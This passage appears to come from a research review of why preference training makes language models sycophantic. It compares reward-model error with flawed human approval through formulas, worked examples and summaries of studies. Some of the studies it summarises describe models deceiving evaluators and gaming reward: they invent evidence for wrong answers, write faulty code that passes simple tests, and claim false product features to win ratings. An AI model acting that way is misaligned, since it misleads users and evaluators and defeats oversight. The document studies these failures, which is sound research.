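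Real reward models make errors, and Shapira and colleagues also put a limit on how much these can matter. Let ε be the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If raters favor agreement 60–40 and the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, the right-hand side is 0.405 − ε/0.16. The gap must then be positive when the average error is below 6.5 percentage points. By the same reasoning, if raters favor correction 60–40, a reward model with errors that small cannot favor agreement on average, so the proxy-failure view can be right only if the errors are larger.

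More data will not always shrink the error. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which preferences are circular. Raters prefer an agreeing response to one correction, that correction to a second, and the second to the agreeing response. The average log-odds are 0.32 in favor of agreement, but the best-fitting scores are 0.07 higher for correction.

These results show that human bias alone can produce sycophancy, but not that it usually does. The link to human votes assumes that the reward model reproduces every preference, so R_train − R_human is zero. Gao and colleagues made the opposite simplification by using one model to represent both human approval and the intended target. Shapira and colleagues found positive reward gaps in open reward models on a substantial minority of prompts, but the scores do not show whether human approval has the same gaps.

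### When averages mislead

A majority of votes for agreement does not guarantee a positive reward gap. Suppose nine agreeing responses in ten beat any correction 60–40, while the tenth is so obsequious that it loses 99 times in 100. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of the pairs. But the log-odds are 0.405 for a 60–40 win and −4.6 for a 99–1 loss, so the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1, which favors correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins nearly every comparison, if its rare losses are lopsided enough.

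In this example, though, the negative gap predicts the result poorly. Very weak training lowers agreement slightly, but the effect reverses at about β = 0.1. At β = 5, a model that started at 20% agreement ends at 63%, almost as high as it would have been without the groveling answers. Training has taught the model not to grovel, but ordinary agreeing answers still score higher than corrections.

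The opposite reversal is also possible. In a second construction by Shapira and colleagues, all agreeing responses score 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score much higher. Suppose one correction in twenty is tactful enough to score 3. Agreement still scores 0.85 higher than correction on average, and at β = 1 its rate rises from 20% to 26%. Above β = 1.36, agreement falls below its starting rate, and at β = 5 the model almost never agrees, because training has concentrated on the tactful correction.

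Best-of-N behaves similarly. It changes the agreement rate by N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1)), where A again marks agreeing responses and U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. For large N, U^(N − 1) is negligible except for the top-scoring responses. Under strong optimization by either method, the most popular responses therefore determine the outcome. Whether people like the best flattery more than the best correction may matter more than whether they like the typical flattering answer.

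### Four ways approval can be flawed

Raters may choose the agreeing answer for several reasons, and these differ in what it would take to change the raters' minds.

Some raters cannot tell that the answer is wrong. A rater who knows nothing about the Great Wall sees two fluent captions, one less pleasant to read than the other. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, which gave them good reason to look for errors, but allowed them only three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program. After the models were trained with RLHF, the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tend to run. No user had stated an opinion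 in these tasks, so the result concerns persuasive errors more than sycophancy, but the same raters would presumably also miss an error that a user had introduced.

A rater may also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as on Chatbot Arena, than when somebody else does. Suppose people who hold a false belief choose agreement over correction 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If users who hold the belief judge the answers to their own prompts, agreement wins 90% of the votes. If independent raters judge them and 30% of these raters hold the belief, agreement wins 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%, and the reward favors correction instead. With these numbers, independent raters favor correction only if fewer than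 43% of them share the error, so using them would do little to reduce agreement with popular myths.

Other raters recognize the flattery and like it anyway. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reviews studies in which flattery from a computer improved people's evaluations even when they could see it was insincere or inaccurate.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

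Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, this version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for a strongly sycophantic one. Yet among 200 people who discussed policy questions with one of the versions, the objective one got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average for respect was 3.66 on a five-point scale, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

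This is weaker evidence that people prefer false answers than it may appear. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and they point out that participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The sycophantic versions did no better than the uninstructed one, which suggests that extra flattery soon stops increasing approval.

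Ratings can also come too early. A rater can't tell from an answer alone whether a planned restaurant will succeed, but praise for the plan makes success seem more likely, so the answer seems better. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a difference between foresight value, the benefit people expect given what they believe after the conversation, and hindsight value, the benefit to expect given the actual state of the world. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has the resolution they need and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot falsely claims that it does and makes the shopper 90% sure, the foresight value of buying it rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer that leads to no purchase is worth 0 on both measures, so a rater who judges at the end of the conversation will prefer the lie.

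Liang and colleagues trained chatbots in a simulated shop where only the chatbot could see the product details. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A larger language model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings, so the results show how immediate ratings can mislead training, but they don't measure how often people misjudge in this way.

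Finally, the person who approves of a reply may not be the person it harms. Somebody who describes a quarrel with a friend may enjoy hearing that the friend was entirely at fault, but the friend does not get to rate the reply. According to Naveed and Fain's summary of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, sycophantic replies about such conflicts made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship. Giving the user more time or information would not necessarily change the rating, because the user may be satisfied with the result.

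Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress at work could shift which responses paid raters reward. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but their statistical point applies to all four flaws. Independent errors around a stable preference tend to cancel as the number of raters grows, but a persistent bias in one direction does not.

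### Is a taste for validation a mistake?

Calling approval flawed can sound paternalistic. People seek encouragement from friends and coaches, and a chatbot company has no obvious authority to decide that they want too much of it. If users enjoy validation and know that is what they are getting, perhaps models should be trained to provide it.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Compared with people who picked the challenging AI, those who picked the sycophantic one more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they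 were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that they picked it because they enjoyed talking to it, more than because they mistook its flattery for wisdom.

Agreement may also do little harm in some tasks. Naveed and Fain had 198 other participants revise emails with feedback from the same four versions of the model, and detected no difference in the quality of the final drafts. They acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy for better criticism to matter.

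The objection is convincing about tone. R* includes serving the user, and a pleasant conversation can be part of that. But someone who wants to feel understood hasn't asked for a false caption, and a chatbot can correct the claim about the wall kindly. People's wishes also conflict. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, participants mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. Both these answers and the choices people make after a pleasant conversation are evidence of what they want.

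Even if a taste for validation is legitimate, it would not justify optimizing a single model hard for the most popular style. In the experiment with three AIs, 45.4% of participants chose the neutral or the challenging one, but such a model would give nearly everyone the sycophantic style. The participants also chose after only a short conversation, while the paper's other studies found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying over time. A user could hardly take that effect into account when choosing.

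### Why votes alone cannot settle it

A deeper objection is that nobody can tell from choices alone whether people made a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behavior as the product of a hidden reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a hidden "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

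Applied to a rater who picks the agreeing caption, at least four explanations fit:

- The rater wants agreement and chooses it competently.
- The rater wants correction and always chooses the opposite of what would satisfy that wish.
- The rater wants nothing in particular and clicks on agreement out of habit.
- The rater wants the truth but knows too little about the wall to recognize it.

All four explanations predict the same vote, although most people would find the last one reasonable and the second absurd. Collecting more votes therefore cannot show which is correct, even if the researcher learns exactly what the rater would choose in every situation.

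Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first three kinds of explanation are among the simplest available, because each needs little more than a description of the behavior itself. A realistic explanation must also specify which biases people have and how strong they are. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves an explanation about equally complex, so we cannot use simplicity to tell even whether the rater favors or opposes agreement.

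This objection affects the two views differently. A researcher can measure R_train − R_human by comparing scores with votes, without deciding what anyone wants, but can't measure R_human − R* this way because no one can infer R* from votes alone. The flawed-approval view therefore needs a standard from outside the votes. So does the claim that approval is the right target, because it assumes that raters want whatever they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that people rely on them whenever they judge one another irrational.

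Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. When raters cannot tell that a claim is false, the standard can be the facts, which do not depend on anyone's psychology. When raters judge too early, the standard can be their own verdict once they know the outcome. Objecting to approval because it harms a third party requires a moral judgment, though a widely shared one. The hardest case is a user who understands the flattery, enjoys it, harms nobody and would choose it again. A developer who called that choice a mistake would have to claim to know the user's interests better than the user does.

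People can agree fairly well on such standards when someone writes them down. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* counts a response as sycophantic only if it both shifts toward a cue from the user and falls short of a norm such as accuracy. Three annotators applied this test independently to 48 interactions. They agreed most on the value judgment of whether a response fell short of the norm, although that would seem to be the most subjective part of the test. Their agreement on it was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue. Two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

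## What each view predicts

Both views predict that preference training can make a chatbot more sycophantic, so a rise in sycophancy does not show which one is right. Researchers need observations for which the two views make different predictions.

### One chatbot, two explanations

Suppose a reward model scores agreement 0.405 higher than correction. This difference is accurate if 60% of raters prefer agreement, but has the wrong sign if 60% prefer correction. In both cases, training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^5 = 7.59, so a model that starts at 20% agreement (odds of 0.25) reaches 65.5% (odds of 1.90).

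An experiment by Shapira and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They found that best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on prompts where a reward model favored agreement and reduced it on the other prompts. This is good evidence that the learned reward drives the change, but it doesn't show whether people share the reward model's preference.

Now suppose that new raters compare a response from the trained model with one from the starting model. Only the new response agrees with the user in 0.655 × 0.8 = 52.4% of the pairs, and only the old one in 0.345 × 0.2 = 6.9%. In the other 40.7% both responses are of the same kind, and the raters split evenly. The new response therefore wins

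first world: 0.524 × 0.6 + 0.069 × 0.4 + 0.407 × 0.5 = 54.5%

second world: 0.524 × 0.4 + 0.069 × 0.6 + 0.407 × 0.5 = 45.5%

The two worlds now differ slightly. A researcher would need nearly 500 comparisons to put either result two standard errors from an even split. Leaving out the pairs of the same kind would change the shares to 57.7% and 42.3% and reduce the number of comparisons needed to about 170.

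### Six tests

The table gives predictions for prompts where the user is wrong. The three columns for reward-model error assume that people prefer correction, or at most moderate validation. The last column assumes that raters prefer agreement and that the reward model is accurate.

| Test | Regressional error (noise unrelated to agreement) | Error correlated with agreement | Extremal error (on unusual responses) | Flawed approval |
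|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human ratings as pressure rises | Rise, but less than the score | Fall from the start | Rise, then fall | Rise or level off |
| More comparisons from the same raters | Sycophancy hardly changes | Less sycophancy if the reward model learns when agreement is wrong | Ratings peak later and higher | As much sycophancy, or more |
| A larger reward model | Sycophancy hardly changes | Less sycophancy if it can check the claims | Ratings peak later and higher | As much sycophancy, or more |
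| Disagreement among independently trained reward models | Present, but unrelated to agreement | Low if they learned the same error | Grows with pressure | Low |
| Better-informed raters | Little change | Could go either way | Little change | Less sycophancy if raters lacked knowledge, but not if they like flattery |
| Very weak optimization | Sycophancy falls | Sycophancy rises and ratings fall | Ratings rise, with little excess flattery | Sycophancy and ratings both rise |

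### Ratings at low and high pressure

Under the KL-penalized objective, average approval changes with β at a rate equal to the covariance between approval and the learned reward over the current model's responses. If the reward model is accurate, the learned reward equals approval, so this covariance is the variance of approval, which cannot be negative. Fresh ratings from the same kind of raters may then level off as β grows, but they cannot fall. If they do fall, the reward model's estimates of approval must be wrong for some responses.

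At very weak pressure, the covariance is the one among the starting model's responses, so a developer can estimate it before any training. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, approximate the gain in human ratings at a small KL divergence K by

A√K + BK, where A = √2 × Cov(approval, learned reward) / standard deviation of the learned reward

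and B describes how the curve begins to bend. In the two worlds, A is +0.23 and −0.23. Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from repeated human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Their forecasts for other items in the same datasets beat forecasts based on A alone or on how consistent the raters were. They checked the method only up to K = 0.10, however. The two-world example reaches 0.07 at β = 2 and 0.49 at β = 5, so the forecast would cover only the first part of training.

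A test at weak pressure can also miss extremal error. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two ordinary responses 49% of the time each and a third response 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that favors the rare response. If the responses have acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others, their rewards are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.64. Average acceptability starts at 0.69 and rises to 0.82 as pressure increases to β = 10, where the rare response makes up 9% of the output. By β = 50, that response makes up 86% of the output, and average acceptability has fallen to 0.47. If the rare response were extravagant praise, the developer would at first see only an improvement in average acceptability.

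### More data and larger reward models

If sycophancy comes from misread preferences, more comparisons should reduce it, but perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-N could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. By this formula, doubling the 300,000 comparisons would add only about a tenth of what the increase from 600 to 300,000 had added. A developer who doubled the data and saw no change in sycophancy would therefore have little evidence against the proxy-failure view. (As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large reward model stood in for the human raters.)

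More comparisons with the same mix of claims would not correct a reward model that has learned to reward agreement in general, a risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues see in datasets with many valid claims. Comparisons in which the user is wrong would test the explanation much better.

A larger reward model can help because it may check claims that a smaller one cannot. In the earlier table of reward models, the larger Skywork-Qwen model sided with mistaken users less often than the smaller one. This fits proxy failure if people shown the same answers would have picked the right ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Fein and colleagues filtered the questions by what each model already got right.

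### When reward models disagree

Reward models trained separately on the same comparisons should agree where the data are clear, and may disagree elsewhere. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, varying the random seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. These models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when the researchers optimized a summarization model against one of them, the reward models increasingly disagreed about its outputs. Extremal error predicts this pattern. If reward models disagreed about flattering responses in particular, at least some of them would be misjudging what people like.

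Low disagreement among reward models is much harder to interpret. In the same experiments, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers from a chat assistant were lists. Roughly half of the answers were lists after training with three of the five reward models in an ensemble, and after training with the ensemble itself. The human comparisons contained no detectable preference for lists, so several reward models had apparently made the same mistake. Reward models that had all learned a real human bias would also agree with one another.

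Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot show whether people like agreement or the reward models all overrate it. Each model's score can be written as human approval plus an error, so adding a bonus for agreement to approval and subtracting the same bonus from every error leaves all the scores unchanged.

Their formulas also show that reward models can agree closely even when their average score is far off. Suppose five reward models have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between any two. Their scores vary around their average with a variance of only 0.16, but the average itself has an error variance of 0.84. If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance around the average would be 0.8 and the average's error variance would be 0.2.

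Human ratings can provide the missing outside check, but noise in a single set of ratings can't be distinguished from an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two sets of ratings with independent errors can remove this noise, though a bias common to both sets of raters would remain.

### Better-informed raters

On the flawed-approval view, giving raters the facts should reduce sycophancy in cases where raters chose agreement out of ignorance. In a related result, Wen and colleagues report that wrong answers from models trained on correctness itself misled evaluators far less often than wrong answers from models trained on the usual rewards.

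If the reward model has learned a crude rule, better raters could make sycophancy worse. In the earlier example, a reward model that ignored the truth of the user's claim gave agreement an advantage of 1.05. Suppose the raters, who favored the better answer 80–20, improve to 95–5. With users still right 90% of the time, agreement wins 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the comparisons, and its advantage grows to 1.82. But learning when users are wrong would now reduce the training loss by 0.21 instead of 0.07. The net effect depends on whether this larger reduction is enough to make the reward model learn when users are wrong.

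### The overshoot test

People may like some validation and dislike a lot of it. Take the earlier curve, in which approval of a response with x units of praise is x − x²/4 and peaks at x = 2. Let the starting model's praise be normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An accurate reward model has the same peak, and training against it moves average praise to

(2 + β) / (4 + β/2)

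Average praise is 1.1 at β = 5 and 1.6 at β = 20, and it never passes 2 however large β becomes. If the reward model instead adds 0.75 to the reward for every unit of praise, the average is 0.5 + 0.1875β. It then passes 2, the amount people like most, at β = 8 and reaches 4.25 at β = 20, where people like the responses less than they would like responses with no praise.

If raters find a trained chatbot too flattering and prefer its earlier, less flattering version, the reward model probably mispredicted their preferences. Training with an accurate reward model would have stopped increasing flattery near the level raters like most. This test is useful because it doesn't require judging what is true or good for the user. The flawed-approval view readily explains flattery only when raters enjoy it.

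Evidence of a reward-model error has to come from the same kind of raters judging under the same conditions, so complaints from the public are not enough. Someone might choose the more flattering reply in every comparison and still tire of the chatbot after a week. An accurate model of those choices would produce this result, so the fault would lie in relying on immediate approval. The public may also like flattery less than the raters did. A small overshoot in flattery could also come from the training algorithm, since a real language model cannot adjust to each prompt as precisely as the exact solution does.

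Passing the test does not clear the reward model either. It may exaggerate a preference for praise without pushing the chatbot beyond the peak.

### Where the tests fail

When sycophancy has both causes, a rise in rater approval can hide the reward model's error. Suppose raters favor agreement 55–45 and the reward model exaggerates this to 80–20. At β = 5, a model that starts at 20% agreement ends at 99.6%. Fresh raters prefer its new responses to the old ones 54% of the time, as the flawed-approval view predicts. But an accurate reward model would have produced only 41% agreement, so most of the increase in agreement comes from the exaggeration. Mixed causes are likely in practice, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validating answers varies with the dataset and the kind of claim.

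Fresh ratings are also unreliable if training makes the responses more persuasive. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. For programs, the learned reward was whether the code passed two simple tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, so there was little sign that it badly misrepresented what evaluators preferred. Evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on each one.

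Human ratings could also rise if sycophancy is a reward-model error. In that case, raters prefer a plain correction to a plain agreeing answer, but the reward model wrongly favors agreement. Training might then produce agreeing answers so persuasive that raters come to prefer them, and it would look as if the reward model had accurately learned what raters approve of. To detect this, a researcher would also have to ask people which plain answer they prefer, and give some raters the facts.

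Three questions therefore need answers from data:

- When the user is wrong, do people prefer agreement or correction?
- Do reward models favor agreement more than people do?
- As optimization pressure rises, does human approval rise along with sycophancy, or does it start to fall?

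## Whether people prefer agreement when the user is wrong

When a user is wrong, people on average seem to slightly prefer responses that agree with the user, but this preference varies widely between settings. The evidence comes from the comparisons that developers collect for training and from experiments where people talk to chatbots that flatter them more or less.

### An early regression

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature counts as +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. They then fitted

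P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where each φ is a feature's value and each α is the weight that raters give it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of a learned score. It predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which response raters preferred, though it was not always the best predictor. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but strong optimization can amplify even an effect of that size.

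The regression holds truthfulness fixed while it estimates the value of matching the user's beliefs. When the user is wrong, a response can rarely have both, so the two weights pull against each other. The formula also gives belief-matching the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Raters who liked agreement only with users who were right could still produce a positive weight. (In a separate experiment on common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer truthful answers, though not reliably.)

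### An audit that checks the user's claim

To study what raters prefer when the user is wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the user's claims. The judge classifies each claim in a user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), with clarifying questions, neutral replies and replies that leave out the problem in between. If a claim calls for correction and the response doesn't challenge it, the judge flags inappropriate agreement.

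The judge's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 responses, and the verdict of a panel of five experts on 93% of 99 others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries each choose among four responses. The margin in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred response is more agreeable, minus the share where it is less agreeable. The last column excludes ties.

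| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Preferred response less agreeable | Margin | Wins for the more agreeable response, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, which is a fair description of the data. But a reward model learns little about agreement from pairs in which both responses agree with the user equally. When the responses differ in agreement, the more agreeable one wins 59% of the time in two of the datasets, close to the 60–40 split in the earlier example. However, these figures cover every kind of claim, including the many true ones that a good answer should endorse.

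The flag for inappropriate agreement measures more directly whether people prefer agreement when the user is wrong. In Chatbot Arena, the judge flagged only the preferred response in 10.9% of pairs and only the rejected one in 8.8%. The corresponding figures are 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. So when the judge flagged exactly one of the two responses, people had chosen that response 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF percentages are each based on more than 2,500 pairs, so their differences from 50% are unlikely to be due to chance.

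If reward models reproduced these preferences accurately, a chatbot that started at 20% inappropriate agreement would reach 42%, 55% and 21% respectively at β = 5. This is only a rough estimate of the effect such small margins could have, because it assumes every prompt has the average split.

The audit may understate the preference because LLM judges often disagree about which of two responses is more validating. On the 14,201 pairs that three judges all graded, any two of them gave the same answer for only 54% to 61%. Random mistakes of this kind pull a margin toward zero, though all three judges still found a positive margin in every dataset. The audit could also overstate the preference because, unlike the regression, it does not hold other qualities fixed. If the more agreeable response also tended to be more detailed or better written, people may have chosen it for that reason.

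Raters tended to reject the opposite fault, challenging a user who is right. When exactly one response did this, people chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. Except in HH-RLHF, where the two effects were about equal, people punished unwarranted challenges far more consistently than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. Training on such choices gives a reward model strong evidence that contradicting users is bad and much weaker evidence about when it is good. Under conditions close to these, a reward model could learn to favor agreement in general from raters who mostly cared about accuracy.

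### Who is rating, and whose claim it is

The margins look very different once the claims are sorted by validity and subject.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
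| Unsupported, about what the user is like | too few | too few | −7.7% |

On moral and interpersonal questions where the user is wrong, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favor validation, HH-RLHF crowdworkers barely do, and Community Alignment annotators slightly favor the less validating response. The evidence can therefore support either view, depending on the dataset.

Suppose a reward model ignored whether the claim was valid and learned only the average margin for its dataset. Trained on HH-RLHF, it would learn a margin of +10.6% where raters had shown +3.4% for these invalid claims, exaggerating a small preference. On Community Alignment it would learn +1.5% instead of −2.3%, which has the wrong sign. On Chatbot Arena it would learn +8.6% instead of +23.4%, so it would favor agreement with such claims less than the voters did. Correcting the error would therefore reduce sycophancy on the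 first two datasets, but on Chatbot Arena it would make a chatbot more willing to tell people that they had behaved well when they hadn't.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to how each dataset collects its ratings. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers play the part of such users, and Community Alignment annotators may treat the task as a judgment about values. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward sycophancy more when they judge replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters and HH-RLHF crowdworkers show almost identical margins for valid factual claims, so the voters do not simply like agreement more. The two groups differ when someone has behaved badly and would rather not hear it, which is also when judging replies to one's own prompt should matter most.

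The results by stakes fit the same pattern. As the user's claim becomes more consequential, the margin in favor of agreement rises from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people want reassurance when the problem is their own and a correct answer when they are acting out someone else's.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The datasets also differ in their topics and in the responses on offer. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different models. Community Alignment's American annotators also favored agreement with invalid factual claims, by a margin of +10.1%. Without ties, the more agreeable response wins 60% of the time, the same rate as in the Great Wall example. That figure comes from only 375 pairs, or roughly 125 choices, so it could be off by 7 points or more in either direction. The same annotators preferred *less*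 validating replies to contested claims about themselves, by 14.2%. Language does not explain why Community Alignment differs from the other datasets, because its overall margin is still only +0.7% among English-language conversations.

Even on Chatbot Arena, users' preference for validation varies. When users were wrong but had signaled that they were open to disagreement, they slightly preferred the less agreeable response, by 3.5%. Users who ask whether they are right seem to reward different answers than users who assert that they are.

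Human approval (R_human) therefore depends on whom the developer asks and what role the developer gives them. If an LLM judge replaces the raters, the wording of its instructions can itself bias judgments toward agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show in a separate experiment. The audit examined people's choices without training any reward models on them, so it doesn't show how faithfully a reward model would learn these distinctions.

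### What users reward in conversation

Preference datasets record quick choices between texts that weren't designed to differ in sycophancy. In experiments, researchers can vary sycophancy deliberately and ask people what they thought of the conversation.

The published version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being someone whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more in the two experiments that used the same trust scale and the same AI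 label throughout.

One of the experiments varied the style of replies as well as their content. Participants' quality ratings showed no detectable difference between warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones, so tone alone probably does not explain the preference. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many saw agreement as a sign of good judgment rather than flattery.

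The experiments had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as implicit approval. The results may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. The evidence about users who are wrong is also limited. The Reddit scenarios came with a verdict against the user, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, which the researchers deliberately kept ambiguous.

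*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in an experiment where 391 people sought advice on a personal situation. They rated the sycophantic AI higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73), but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Both AIs had the same instructions about tone, although the researchers also used a second model call to remove affirming language from the neutral AI's replies. People therefore like active validation, not just the absence of criticism.

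People do not seem to tire of agreement quickly either. In a longer experiment in the same paper, 1,364 people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, on topics the researchers chose because the user might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Participants consistently found the sycophantic AI more understanding and helpful than the others, and the feeling of being understood grew over time. Immediate approval may still be a poor guide to what people would want after longer use, but their ratings of the AI did not show this within three weeks.

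In the study by Naveed and Fain, the "objective" version, which best kept its right answers under pressure, averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. All versions scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test where no user expressed an opinion, so the instructions had not made the model less knowledgeable.

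The participants who gave these ratings discussed questions such as whether a four-day week should become standard, on which nobody was plainly wrong. They were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the uninstructed version. Some may have found that unpleasant and rated the AI lower for it. On a question with a right answer, losing confidence might have been a first step toward correcting a mistake, and these ratings don't show whether people would have appreciated it more in that case.

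### Where approval peaks

If people simply liked agreement, approval should keep rising as chatbots become more sycophantic. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested this with about 1,000 participants, who read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. After each came a reply at one of five levels:

- critical, which challenges the user's perspective
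- neutral, which takes no side
- affirmative, which gives polite and limited support
- sycophantic, which sides with the user and praises them
- hyper-sycophantic, which glorifies the user's perspective

Participants trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical, but both ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks. In most conditions, participants also found affirmative replies the warmest, but in personal relationship conflicts they found the most extravagant replies warmer still.

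This is the hump-shaped curve that the overshoot test relies on. It fits badly with the idea that human raters will reward any amount of flattery. But the participants judged replies to other people's conflicts, as crowdworkers do, and effusive praise is probably easier to recognize as flattery when it is meant for someone else. They also rated trust, competence and warmth rather than choosing which AI to keep using.

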